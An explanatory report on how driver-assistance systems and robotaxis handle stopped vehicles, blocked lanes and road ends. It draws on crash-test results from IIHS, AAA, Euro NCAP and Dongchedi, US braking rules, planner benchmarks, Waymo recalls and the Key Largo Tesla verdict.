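The car can also make things worse by speeding up once the lead vehicle has gone, because its cruise control is still set to 90 km/h. The Tesla in Culver City sped up in this way before it hit the fire engine.

### Results from 2018 to 2022

The insurers' institute IIHS (2018) tested five cars whose emergency braking it had rated superior: a BMW 5-series, a Mercedes-Benz E-Class, a Tesla Model 3, a Tesla Model S and a Volvo S90. Engineers first drove each car at a stationary dummy at 31 mph with adaptive cruise control (ACC) off, so that only automatic emergency braking (AEB) could stop the car. Both Teslas hit the dummy.

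The engineers repeated the test with ACC on, in multiple runs at close, middle and far following distances. All five cars stopped. Four slowed gently at 0.2 to 0.3 g, so they must have started braking at least 33 to 49 metres away. The Volvo braked only 1.1 seconds before it would have crashed, at 1.1 g, which is about as hard as a car can brake. All five cars also avoided the dummy in the cut-out test, but the lead vehicle changed lanes about 4.3 seconds before they would have hit it, which gave them more time than Euro NCAP allows.

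The same cars did worse on public roads, where every one except the Model 3 failed at some point to respond to a stopped vehicle. IIHS engineer Jessica Jermakian was driving the E-Class at about 55 mph, with no car to follow, towards a pickup truck waiting at a traffic light. The system briefly detected the truck, then lost it, and the car kept going until Jermakian braked. A car needs about three times as much braking distance at 55 mph as at 31 mph, so the track test was much easier.

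The Model 3 was the only car that missed no stopped vehicles, but also the one that IIHS criticised for false braking. In 180 miles it slowed unexpectedly 12 times, seven of them at tree shadows on the road. This is only one car on a short drive, but the result fits the trade-off that Ford describes.

Euro NCAP began testing highway assistance in the same year. Its *2018 Automated Driving Tests* (2018) reported that ACC generally did very well behind slower or braking cars but was less consistent with stopped ones. Euro NCAP concluded that only an alert driver could prevent a collision in the harder cut-in and cut-out tests.

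AAA added a simulated disabled vehicle to its closed-course tests in 2020, and cars hit it in 66% of runs, at an average speed of 25 mph. AAA's *Study* (2022) tested a Subaru Forester, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3 at a proving ground in California. All three consistently braked for a slower car or cyclist moving in the same direction. But when a foam car came towards them partly in their lane, all three hit it head-on, and only one slowed significantly on each run. In 5 of 15 runs, they also hit a cyclist dummy crossing their path.

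The 2022 tests didn't include a stopped car in the lane, but they show that a car can succeed in the most familiar case and fail in another. The cars handled vehicles they approached from behind at a modest difference in speed, but failed when the same foam car faced them. The cyclist result is harder to interpret because AAA pooled the results for the three cars. Five collisions in 15 runs could come from three cars that each fail sometimes, or from one that fails every time.

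### What a Euro NCAP grade covers

Euro NCAP has graded assisted driving since 2020, separately from its star ratings. A new protocol took effect in January 2026. A car can score up to 100 points each for Assistance Competence and Safety Backup. It needs 160 in total for "Very Good", 140 for "Good", 120 for "Moderate" and 100 for "Entry". These thresholds appear in the October 2025 version, Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2025), and the July 2026 revision keeps them.

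Assistance Competence is the lower of two scores, one for how well the car drives and one for how well it keeps the driver involved. A car that steers and brakes very well but lets its driver stop paying attention therefore gets only the second score. This rule is sensible given how the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia behaved.

As a result, a buyer also learns little from the grade about how a car handles stopped vehicles. Cut-outs with cars account for 3 of the 45 points for cruise control, and straight and curved approaches to a stopped car account for another 6. In Safety Backup, the same kinds of test are worth 5 of the 100 points. Together they make up 14 of the 200 points, so a car could hit the stopped car in every one of these tests, get full points for everything else, and still score 186 and be graded "Very Good".

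A rule like Ford's would lower a car's score very little. ACC that ignored stationary objects at about 62 mph and above would pass the tests at up to 90 km/h and fail from 100 km/h upwards, losing half of the 6 points for plain approaches. Both cut-out tests are run below that threshold, so they wouldn't expose the rule.

The grades for nine cars in Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) come from the previous protocol, but they illustrate the same point. The Tesla Model S had the best Safety Backup score, at 94%, and the MG ZS the worst, at 62%, yet both were graded "Moderate". Tesla scored only 30% for Assistance Competence, partly because Euro NCAP considers the name Autopilot misleading and partly because the system resists the driver's steering and then switches off. The Porsche Macan was graded "Very Good", with 85% for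 Assistance Competence and 92% for Safety Backup. Even the Safety Backup score doesn't measure performance with stopped cars alone, since it also covers pedestrians, cyclists, blocked sensors and unresponsive drivers.

The Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both BlueCruise crashes, received a "Good" grade in Euro NCAP's *Auto-Off* (2021). Euro NCAP tested the European version and warns that its results don't necessarily apply to cars sold elsewhere under the same name, but an American buyer could easily have taken the grade as reassurance.

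### Dongchedi's tests at motorway speed

The largest public test took place in China. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a car website owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, published results for 36 cars from more than 20 brands. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reports that Dongchedi worked with the state broadcaster CCTV and closed a section of real highway. The cars drove at about 120 km/h (75 mph), according to Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests*. That is close to the speed of both BlueCruise crashes and much faster than Euro NCAP's cut-out tests.

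Three of the six highway scenarios reported in ITC.ua's *Tesla prevents 216 accidents in a large-scale test of autonomous driving systems* involved stopped vehicles: a parked car revealed when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, a lorry standing partly in the lane at roadworks at night, and an unlit car blocking two lanes. The others were a lane closure for roadworks, a car that merged aggressively across several lanes, and a dummy wild boar that ran into the road. At 120 km/h, a car needs about 86 metres to stop, even with hard braking after a half-second delay, so it has to recognise an unlit car in the dark from a long way off.

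Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reported that Tesla's Model 3 and Model X passed five of the six scenarios. No car passed all six. Testing 36 cars in six scenarios gives 216 runs, which some headlines misreported as 216 crashes, although some of the runs were successful. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives a lower total of 183 highway runs.

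Dongchedi also tested 26 cars in nine scenarios on city streets, for a total of 234 runs (Davidson, 2025, *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations*). In one scenario, 11 cars hit child dummies. Electrek reported that many cars didn't register that they had crashed and drove on until the test driver intervened.

The results caused an outcry in China. According to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*, Dongchedi responded that people had misused its videos to spread false claims, and stressed that no car had passed every test. Regulators repeated that drivers are fully responsible when using assisted driving systems.

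That answer doesn't address the test's main weakness. iChongqing reported that each car faced each scenario only once, and one pass doesn't show whether a car would pass every time or only half the time. If all 36 cars had a 50% chance of passing each of the six scenarios, about four would pass at least five by luck alone. Two Teslas did so, which is harder to explain by luck, so Tesla's lead probably reflects a real difference. The order of the cars further down the list is much less reliable.

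A single crash into a parked vehicle on a closed road shows that a car can fail in that way, whatever its average performance. The test covered many cars and recorded many failures, so it is good evidence that stopped vehicles at motorway speed remained an unsolved problem for Level 2 systems in mid-2025, even though it can't give any one car's failure rate.

The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute later tested more than 40 models in scenarios that included a car ahead disappearing from the lane, and found that the technology had improved significantly overall, according to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025). Without pass rates for each scenario, it's impossible to tell whether the systems got better at handling stopped vehicles.

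China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 and plans for it to take effect in 2027. A mandatory test would matter more to carmakers than a website's ranking because they could not sell a car that failed the test.

### The American braking standard and its deadline

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets requirements for AEB but not for cruise control. The NTSB says the standard's performance requirements address the kind of situation in both BlueCruise crashes, and it used the standard to estimate a lower impact speed for the San Antonio crash.

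FMVSS 127 only partly covers these cases. Both Fords were going faster than 62 mph, the highest speed at which the standard requires a car to avoid the collision. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes an explicit requirement for automatic emergency braking to work in darkness, but that requirement concerns pedestrians. A car could also meet the standard through automatic emergency braking alone, while its adaptive cruise control still ignored stationary vehicles at motorway speed.

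NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider. The amended version, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), kept the deadline of September 2029 for most cars and gave small manufacturers until September 2030. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, challenged the rule in court. Harris and colleagues explain that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

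On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving both deadlines back two years, to 2031 and 2032. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although some trade publications reported the proposal as a decision, including FenderBender in *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency also fears that carmakers might be unable to certify some cars as compliant and so be barred from selling them.

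NHTSA has proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline by two years, partly because of new test results. In preliminary tests of 2025 models for the agency's consumer ratings, AEB performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA (2025) also postponed the updated AEB tests for those ratings from model year 2026 to 2027.

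Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reported that carmakers object mainly to the 62 mph requirement, which they call unrealistic. They also argue that cars built to meet it would drive erratically and confuse their drivers. This argument has some merit. To stop from 62 mph at 8 m/s², with a half-second delay, AEB must trigger 62 metres away, or 2.2 seconds before impact. An attentive driver may still be planning to steer round the obstacle at that point, so hard braking will sometimes be unwanted.

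The same test results can also support keeping the deadline. If current AEB is unreliable in the dark at high speed, drivers who use hands-free systems at 75 mph have less protection than they may assume, and a fixed deadline is one of the few things that would force carmakers to improve AEB. NHTSA could also keep the date but change the requirement, for example by setting a minimum speed reduction at 75 mph, since even partial braking would have helped in San Antonio.

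### What a pass is worth

Carmakers know the published scenarios in advance and can tune their software to them. *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), an overview by the test equipment supplier Humanetics, lists cut-outs at 3 seconds with test cars at 70 and 90 km/h, the same figures as in the 2026 protocol. Manufacturers have therefore had six years to make sure their cars brake in those two cases. Passing these tests does not show that a car would also brake if the lead vehicle left the lane at 2.5 seconds with the test car at 110 km/h.

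Tuning a car for a test is fair if the car becomes better at recognising stopped vehicles. But a pass doesn't show whether engineers improved detection in general or only adjusted a few thresholds until the car stopped in the test.

Euro NCAP's procedures partly meet this objection. The test speed is chosen at random, so a manufacturer takes a risk if it prepares for only a few speeds, and the harder cut-outs at 2 seconds give the car less warning. For stopped motorcycles on a straight road, the laboratory also picks at random between two layouts, one with a car in the next lane and one with a car just in front of the motorcycle. It could do the same for cut-outs by drawing the speed and timing from a range. Cars would then be harder to compare run for run, but a pass would be stronger evidence that a car can handle cut-outs in general.

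The target's shape also limits these tests. A standard dummy looks like an ordinary car from behind, and Euro NCAP places it squarely in the test car's path, which leaves out the unlit and oddly angled vehicles that camera software is most likely to miss. Dongchedi's test with an unlit car across two lanes came closer to such cases. Weather also makes a difference. AAA's 2021 research found that cars hit stopped vehicles in 17% to 33% of runs in rain and other bad conditions.

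IIHS acknowledged in 2018 that track tests are a good way to measure what a system can do in a controlled setting, but not how it performs in traffic. The best illustration is the E-Class, which stopped for the dummy on the track but missed the pickup truck in traffic. A failure on a dry, well-marked track is therefore stronger evidence than a success, because those conditions favour the car and one that passes may still fail on an ordinary road.

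Test results can also become outdated when the software changes. IIHS reported that its Tesla Model 3 ran version 8.1 and its Model S ran version 7.1, and tests of those versions don't establish how the next ones will behave. An update can fix a failure within weeks or make a car fail a test it previously passed, and the owner may have no way of knowing which has happened without a new test.

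## Parked and stopped vehicles that block a city lane

On a city street, a robotaxi usually detects a stopped van ahead in good time. Even a gentle stop from 25 mph takes only about 24 metres, so the range problems that cause missed detections on motorways matter much less. The hard part is working out what the van is doing and whether to wait or go round it. In a car with partial automation (Level 2), the driver can make that decision, but a driverless car (Level 4) has to make it alone or ask a remote assistant. Most of the evidence here therefore comes from driverless cars and from the planning software that researchers write for them.

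### Parked, or only waiting?

A stationary vehicle may be doing one of several things, and each calls for a different response.

| What it is doing | Typical signs | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | lights off, nobody inside, close to the kerb | go round when the way is clear |
| Queuing | brake lights on, a red light or another vehicle just ahead | wait |
| Unloading | hazard lights, open doors, people carrying things | go round slowly, or wait briefly |
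| Broken down | hazard lights, raised bonnet, cones or a warning triangle | go round when the way is clear |
| About to move | indicator on, front wheels turned outwards | hold back and let it out |

Most of these signs are ambiguous. Delivery drivers and stranded motorists both use hazard lights, and a driver who has pulled over to make a phone call may keep a foot on the brake. The gap ahead of the stopped vehicle is often more informative. If the lane beyond a van is empty for 40 metres and the traffic light is green, the van isn't queuing. But a tall van hides the lane beyond it from a car directly behind.

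The software can also learn from waiting. Suppose it starts out thinking that the van is equally likely to be parked or queuing, and that nine out of ten queuing drivers move off within four seconds of the road clearing. If the road clears and the van is still there four seconds later, the probability that it is parked rises to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

Waiting at a red light doesn't help a car distinguish parked vehicles from queuing ones, because neither moves. Even 91% confidence that a vehicle is parked may not be enough to act on. A car that pulled out every time it reached that figure would overtake a queue about once in eleven attempts.

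The categories also overlap. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA said the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the child got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a junction with a stop sign. A vehicle can evidently be queuing and unloading at once, so software that labels it "queuing" still has to allow for a door opening. Waymo says its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The child had minor injuries.

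A self-driving car that mistakes a parked van for queued traffic may wait behind it indefinitely, stranding the passenger and holding up everyone behind. The opposite mistake, treating a queue as parked vehicles, is much more dangerous because the car drives into the oncoming lane with nowhere to pull back in. However, the first mistake is easier to make repeatedly, since vans block lanes all day.

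### Crossing the line or staying put

A planner typically generates several candidate paths, scores each one and picks the best. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, spell out such a scoring rule for a research planner. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the planner multiplies them:

score = collision × drivable area × direction × progress × driving quality

The direction part is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the path runs against traffic. The progress part is 0 for a path that goes nowhere. Driving quality is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress along the route (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2).

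For example, a path that briefly uses the oncoming lane and has a driving quality of 0.9 scores 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45. Staying behind the van scores 0, so the car goes round. If the obstruction is long enough that the direction part drops to 0, going round also scores 0, and the rule gives the car no reason to move. If the path would hit an oncoming car, the collision part lowers the score. A separate check rejects any path on which the planner predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds.

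PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that researchers often use for comparison, can only choose among the paths it generates. It considers five speeds at each of three positions: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side. Moving over one metre is enough to pass a car that juts into the lane, but not a van that fills it. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) explains that if every candidate path breaks a rule, PDM-Closed brakes and stays where it is.

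*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) changes both parts of this design. Its rule-based planner also considers paths along neighbouring lanes, including those with oncoming traffic. When it detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or leaving the normal driving area. This avoids the deadlock, but the planner must detect blockages correctly. If it mistakes a queue of traffic for a blockage, it reduces these penalties when they should still apply in full.

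### How large a gap the car needs

Consider a 6-metre van on a 30 mph street with one lane each way. A robotaxi has stopped 8 metres behind the van to leave room to steer out, and it will be back in its lane 8 metres beyond it. The robotaxi is 5 metres long, so it travels 8 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 27 metres before it is clear of the oncoming lane. From a standstill, at 2 m/s², this takes √(2 × 27 / 2) = 5.2 seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) covers 70 metres in that time. A safety margin of two seconds adds another 27 metres:

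27 m + 70 m + 27 m = 124 m

The oncoming car must therefore be at least 124 metres, or about 9.2 seconds, away when the robotaxi sets off. The robotaxi also has to see that far, which may mean edging out from behind the van. If the obstruction is a queue of five cars, 33 metres long, the required gap grows to about 180 metres, and the robotaxi may have no space to pull back in at the front.

Small changes in caution have a large effect on the wait. If q cars per second come the other way at random intervals, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is:

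(e^(qT) − 1)/q − T

With 300 oncoming cars an hour, the robotaxi waits an average of about 5 seconds for the 9.2-second gap it needs. With 900 an hour, it waits about 27 seconds. If its designers require a 12-second gap, the average wait at 900 cars an hour rises to 64 seconds. A cautious robotaxi can therefore appear stuck even when it has correctly identified the van as parked and is waiting for a gap.

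### Blocked lanes in simulation

Most planners do well in simulations of ordinary traffic, where they rarely have to leave their lane. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built a harder test called interPlan. It adds obstacles, pedestrians or new destinations to real drives from nuPlan, a widely used simulator based on recorded traffic. There are ten scenarios of each of eight types, and half of the 80 involve a parked vehicle, a crash or roadworks in the car's way. The planner receives the exact position of everything around it, so poor sensors can't cause a failure.

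Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. A planner scores zero for a scenario if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind the obstacle. In overtaking and crash-site scenarios, the test drops the penalty for driving on the wrong side because the car has to.

PDM-Closed scored 42 overall, the highest of the existing planners, compared with 92 in ordinary traffic. Almost every planner scored zero at overtaking and at crash sites. PDM-Closed passed the parked car in only one of the ten overtaking scenarios, the one without oncoming traffic. Hallgarten and colleagues then added a language model, Llama-7B, which chose a manoeuvre such as "overtake" or "wait" once a second, and PDM-Closed carried it out. This raised the overall score to 53, but the language model often switched between overtaking and waiting until the car was stuck.

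Mosaic, from 2026, combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner and picks the better path at each moment. It scores 94 in ordinary traffic.

| interPlan scenario | PDM-Closed (2024) | PDM-Closed with Llama-7B (2024) | Mosaic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edging past a parked vehicle | 74 | 93 | 82 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9 | 28 | 27 |
| Passing crashed cars | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Passing roadworks | 18 | 27 | 18 |
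| All 80 scenarios | 42 | 53 | 54 |

Each type has ten scenarios, so one scenario can shift a row's score by up to 10 points, and small differences mean little. But Mosaic scores 30 or less on every type where the car has to do more than edge past.

Other recent papers report higher totals, partly because they use different scenarios. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that PDM-Closed scores 70 on what it calls the full interPlan but 42, matching the original result, on a set called InterPlan10. In the same comparison, the paper's own planner scores 59 and 46, and Flow Planner, a learned planner from *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), scores 62 and 35. RAD-LAD reports 74, but how much that improves on PDM-Closed depends on whether the right comparison is 70 or 42.

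A planner that improves overall doesn't always improve at passing parked vehicles either. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) scored higher overall than an older learned planner, 57 to 53, but slightly lower at edging past parked vehicles, 59 to 60.

Hallgarten and colleagues conclude from these failures that planners don't understand the world well enough to handle rare situations. Ghosh and colleagues argue that many of the "hard" scenarios are geometric problems that a planner can solve once it can change lanes. Ghosh and colleagues have the better case for blocked lanes, since PDM-Closed could not have overtaken a van however well it understood the scene. But interPlan can't show that understanding is unnecessary, because the car is supposed to get past in all 40 of its obstacle scenarios. A planner that goes round every stationary vehicle is therefore never penalised for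 failing to recognise a queue.

Bench2Drive, another common test, runs in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated towns. *WZPlanner* (2026) applies Bench2Drive's procedure to roadworks, with 76 scenarios in three kinds of weather and light. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks with each infraction. A car therefore scores 50 if it breaks no rules but stops permanently halfway, or if it finishes the route but has its score halved for hitting something. interPlan would give zero in both cases. Bench2Drive also measures the share of routes that a car completes successfully. In the roadworks test, SimLingo had the highest success rate, but another system had the highest driving score.

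Better perception alone may not help much. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) ran eight planners in CARLA, and all of them scored between 46 and 53 in the accident scenario. Several of the same planners scored 100 at tasks such as leaving a parking space. PDM-Lite, which reads the exact state of the scene from the simulator, got 48, while TCP, which drives from a camera image, got 53. (Scores this close together could also partly reflect how the simulator marks that scenario.)

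*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) separates perception errors from planning errors more directly. UniAD, a learned system that drives from camera images, hit a car in 182 simulated runs. When a textbook planner replaced UniAD's but used the same perception, it completed the route in 31 of those runs. At least 17% of the crashes were therefore due to planning. The true share could be higher, because the textbook planner has its own weaknesses and leaves the route more often in turns.

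These simulations leave out much of what a human driver would use. interPlan represents vehicles as boxes with a position and a speed, without hazard lights, open doors or a driver at the wheel, so a parked van and a queuing van look the same. The simulated traffic follows simple rules, and by default other cars brake as soon as the planner's car enters their lane. Real drivers may flash their lights to let the car through, or speed up. interPlan also has no human score for comparison. The original human drives score only 15 when replayed, because the obstacles were added afterwards.

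### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo robotaxi came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

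Both impacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes them to a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and didn't follow in its track. Prediction software often relies on the direction a vehicle is pointing, which is usually a good guide but can mislead when the vehicle is being towed. This probably explains the error, but the recall report doesn't give the path that Waymo's software predicted.

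Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, and filed the recall in February 2024. It called the configuration exceptionally rare, which may be true. But rarity protects a fleet less than it protects a single driver, as the second collision shows. Every robotaxi ran the same software, so each one that came upon the pickup was likely to make the same mistake.

### Stopped school buses

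Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. A robotaxi therefore has to treat the bus differently from a delivery van in the same position, and sometimes has to stop for a bus on the other side of the road.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a Waymo that had driven round a stopped school bus, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found one cause that month. The robotaxis had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the robotaxis predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then drove on because their software determined that they were blocking it or another priority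 vehicle.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo vehicles whose software prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus. The report lists 12 citations linked to this fault and no collisions. Waymo finished installing software that fixes the fault on 17 November and filed the recall in December.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles by late November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in one of them, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off. Waymo refused because it considered the software fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school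 bus passing* (2025).

Waymo received at least four more violations in Austin between the update and late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo on East Oltorf Street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students on the other side of the road. The car's system then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives these findings as preliminary. A change to the priority-vehicle feature could not have prevented this error, because the car had waited and then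 acted on a person's wrong answer.

The question suggests that the software could not tell whether the bus's signals were active. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo had met with the district in December to review how to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions".

Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and points to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. That total is weak evidence for this claim without the number of times human drivers and Waymo's cars each met a stopped bus, since there are far more human drivers.

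In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period since then is much longer, so even a lower rate could account for most of the incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA still has to establish what caused the later incidents.

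## Where the road ends, splits or is closed

A road may end at a T-junction, split around a barrier, or close for a night while a crew resurfaces it. In all three cases, the car typically fails by driving on as if its lane continued. A lane blocked by a van or a school bus, by contrast, does continue beyond the vehicle.

Self-driving systems fail at road ends, splits and closures for different reasons. A T-junction stays in place for decades, so almost any map shows it. At a split, success depends on how well the software reads painted lines. Maps made before a temporary closure don't show it.

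### What the car follows

Lane-following software finds the painted lines in the camera image and fits a smooth curve to each. A common form is:

y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³

Here x is the distance ahead and y is how far the line lies to the left or right at that distance. The first coefficient gives the car's current distance from the line, the second gives the angle between the car and the line, and the other two describe the bend. The car steers to stay midway between the two curves. The formula doesn't show where the road ends, so that information has to come from another source, such as a stop sign.

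Lane lines also break off at every ordinary crossroads. Software that stopped working at each gap would be useless outside motorways, so it usually keeps to its last curve for a short time. If it does so for one second, a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres, which takes it across most junctions. At 62 mph, the car travels 28 metres, even if there is no road on the far side.

A map made in advance shows where the road ends, so the planner can prepare to stop long before a camera could detect the junction. This requires a current map and a car that can locate itself on it accurately. Robotaxis typically match lidar readings to the map, which gives their position to within tens of centimetres. A position from satellite navigation alone can be off by several metres, which is enough to put the car in the wrong lane at a split.

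An end-to-end network tends to drive on where the scene resembles ones in which people drove on, and most junctions in its training recordings have a road on the far side. Splits cause a different problem. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of a barrier and half pass 2 metres to the right. If engineers train the network to minimise the average squared error, a path at position p has an error of:

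½(p − 2)² + ½(p + 2)² = p² + 4

This is smallest at p = 0, where the barrier stands. Engineers know about this problem, and many current networks output several separate paths and then select one. That avoids averaging the paths, but the network can still select a bad one.

| Situation | How lane-following can fail | How a prior map can fail | How an end-to-end network can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
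| T-junction or dead end | extends the last curve across the gap | the planner doesn't use it to set the speed | the scene resembles an ordinary crossroads |
| Split around a barrier | takes the space between diverging lines for a lane | the car's position is a metre or two out | wavers between two plausible paths |
| Temporary closure | follows the old paint past the cones | still shows the lane as open | has seen few layouts like this one |

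A lane that ends is a milder version of a dead end. One of its lines slants inwards over a couple of hundred metres, which gives the software good warning if it tracks both lines. If it tracks only the straight line, the car stays a fixed distance from it and ends up on the hard shoulder.

### Key Largo: a T-junction at 62 mph

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from an office in Boca Raton, Florida, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Autopilot was on. He was on a two-lane road that ended at a T-junction in Key Largo. CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025) describes a stop sign and a flashing red light at the junction, and four large red reflectors and a yellow sign with a double-headed arrow across from it.

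McGee told the police, "I dropped my phone, and looked down," according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). McGee bent down to find the phone, and the car crossed the junction at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

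The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* alleged that the car had detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and never applied the emergency brakes. If that is right, the system in Key Largo failed to act on what it had detected, which is a different failure from the late detection in Philadelphia. Autopilot didn't stop for stop signs in 2019, and Tesla added that function the following year.

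The cause is complicated because, according to Tesla, McGee was pressing the accelerator while searching for the phone. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator overrides braking by the adaptive cruise control (ACC) but leaves the automatic steering on. The software therefore kept the car straight in a lane that was about to end, while McGee kept its speed up.

At the trial in Miami in July 2025, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have warned McGee and braked, and that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using it on roads it wasn't designed for. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised NHTSA, testified that McGee thought of the car as a copilot that would stop for obstacles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Tesla blamed the crash solely on McGee, saying that it "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology"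 and that a distracted driver had caused it, Fortune (2025) reported.

Judge Beth Bloom had let the case go to trial because the plaintiffs had enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in their injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025). On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng (2026), which cites Electrek.

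Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and in July several groups filed briefs supporting the company. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, since the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap would be about $129 million.

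In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough to find both that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal appears to be undecided.

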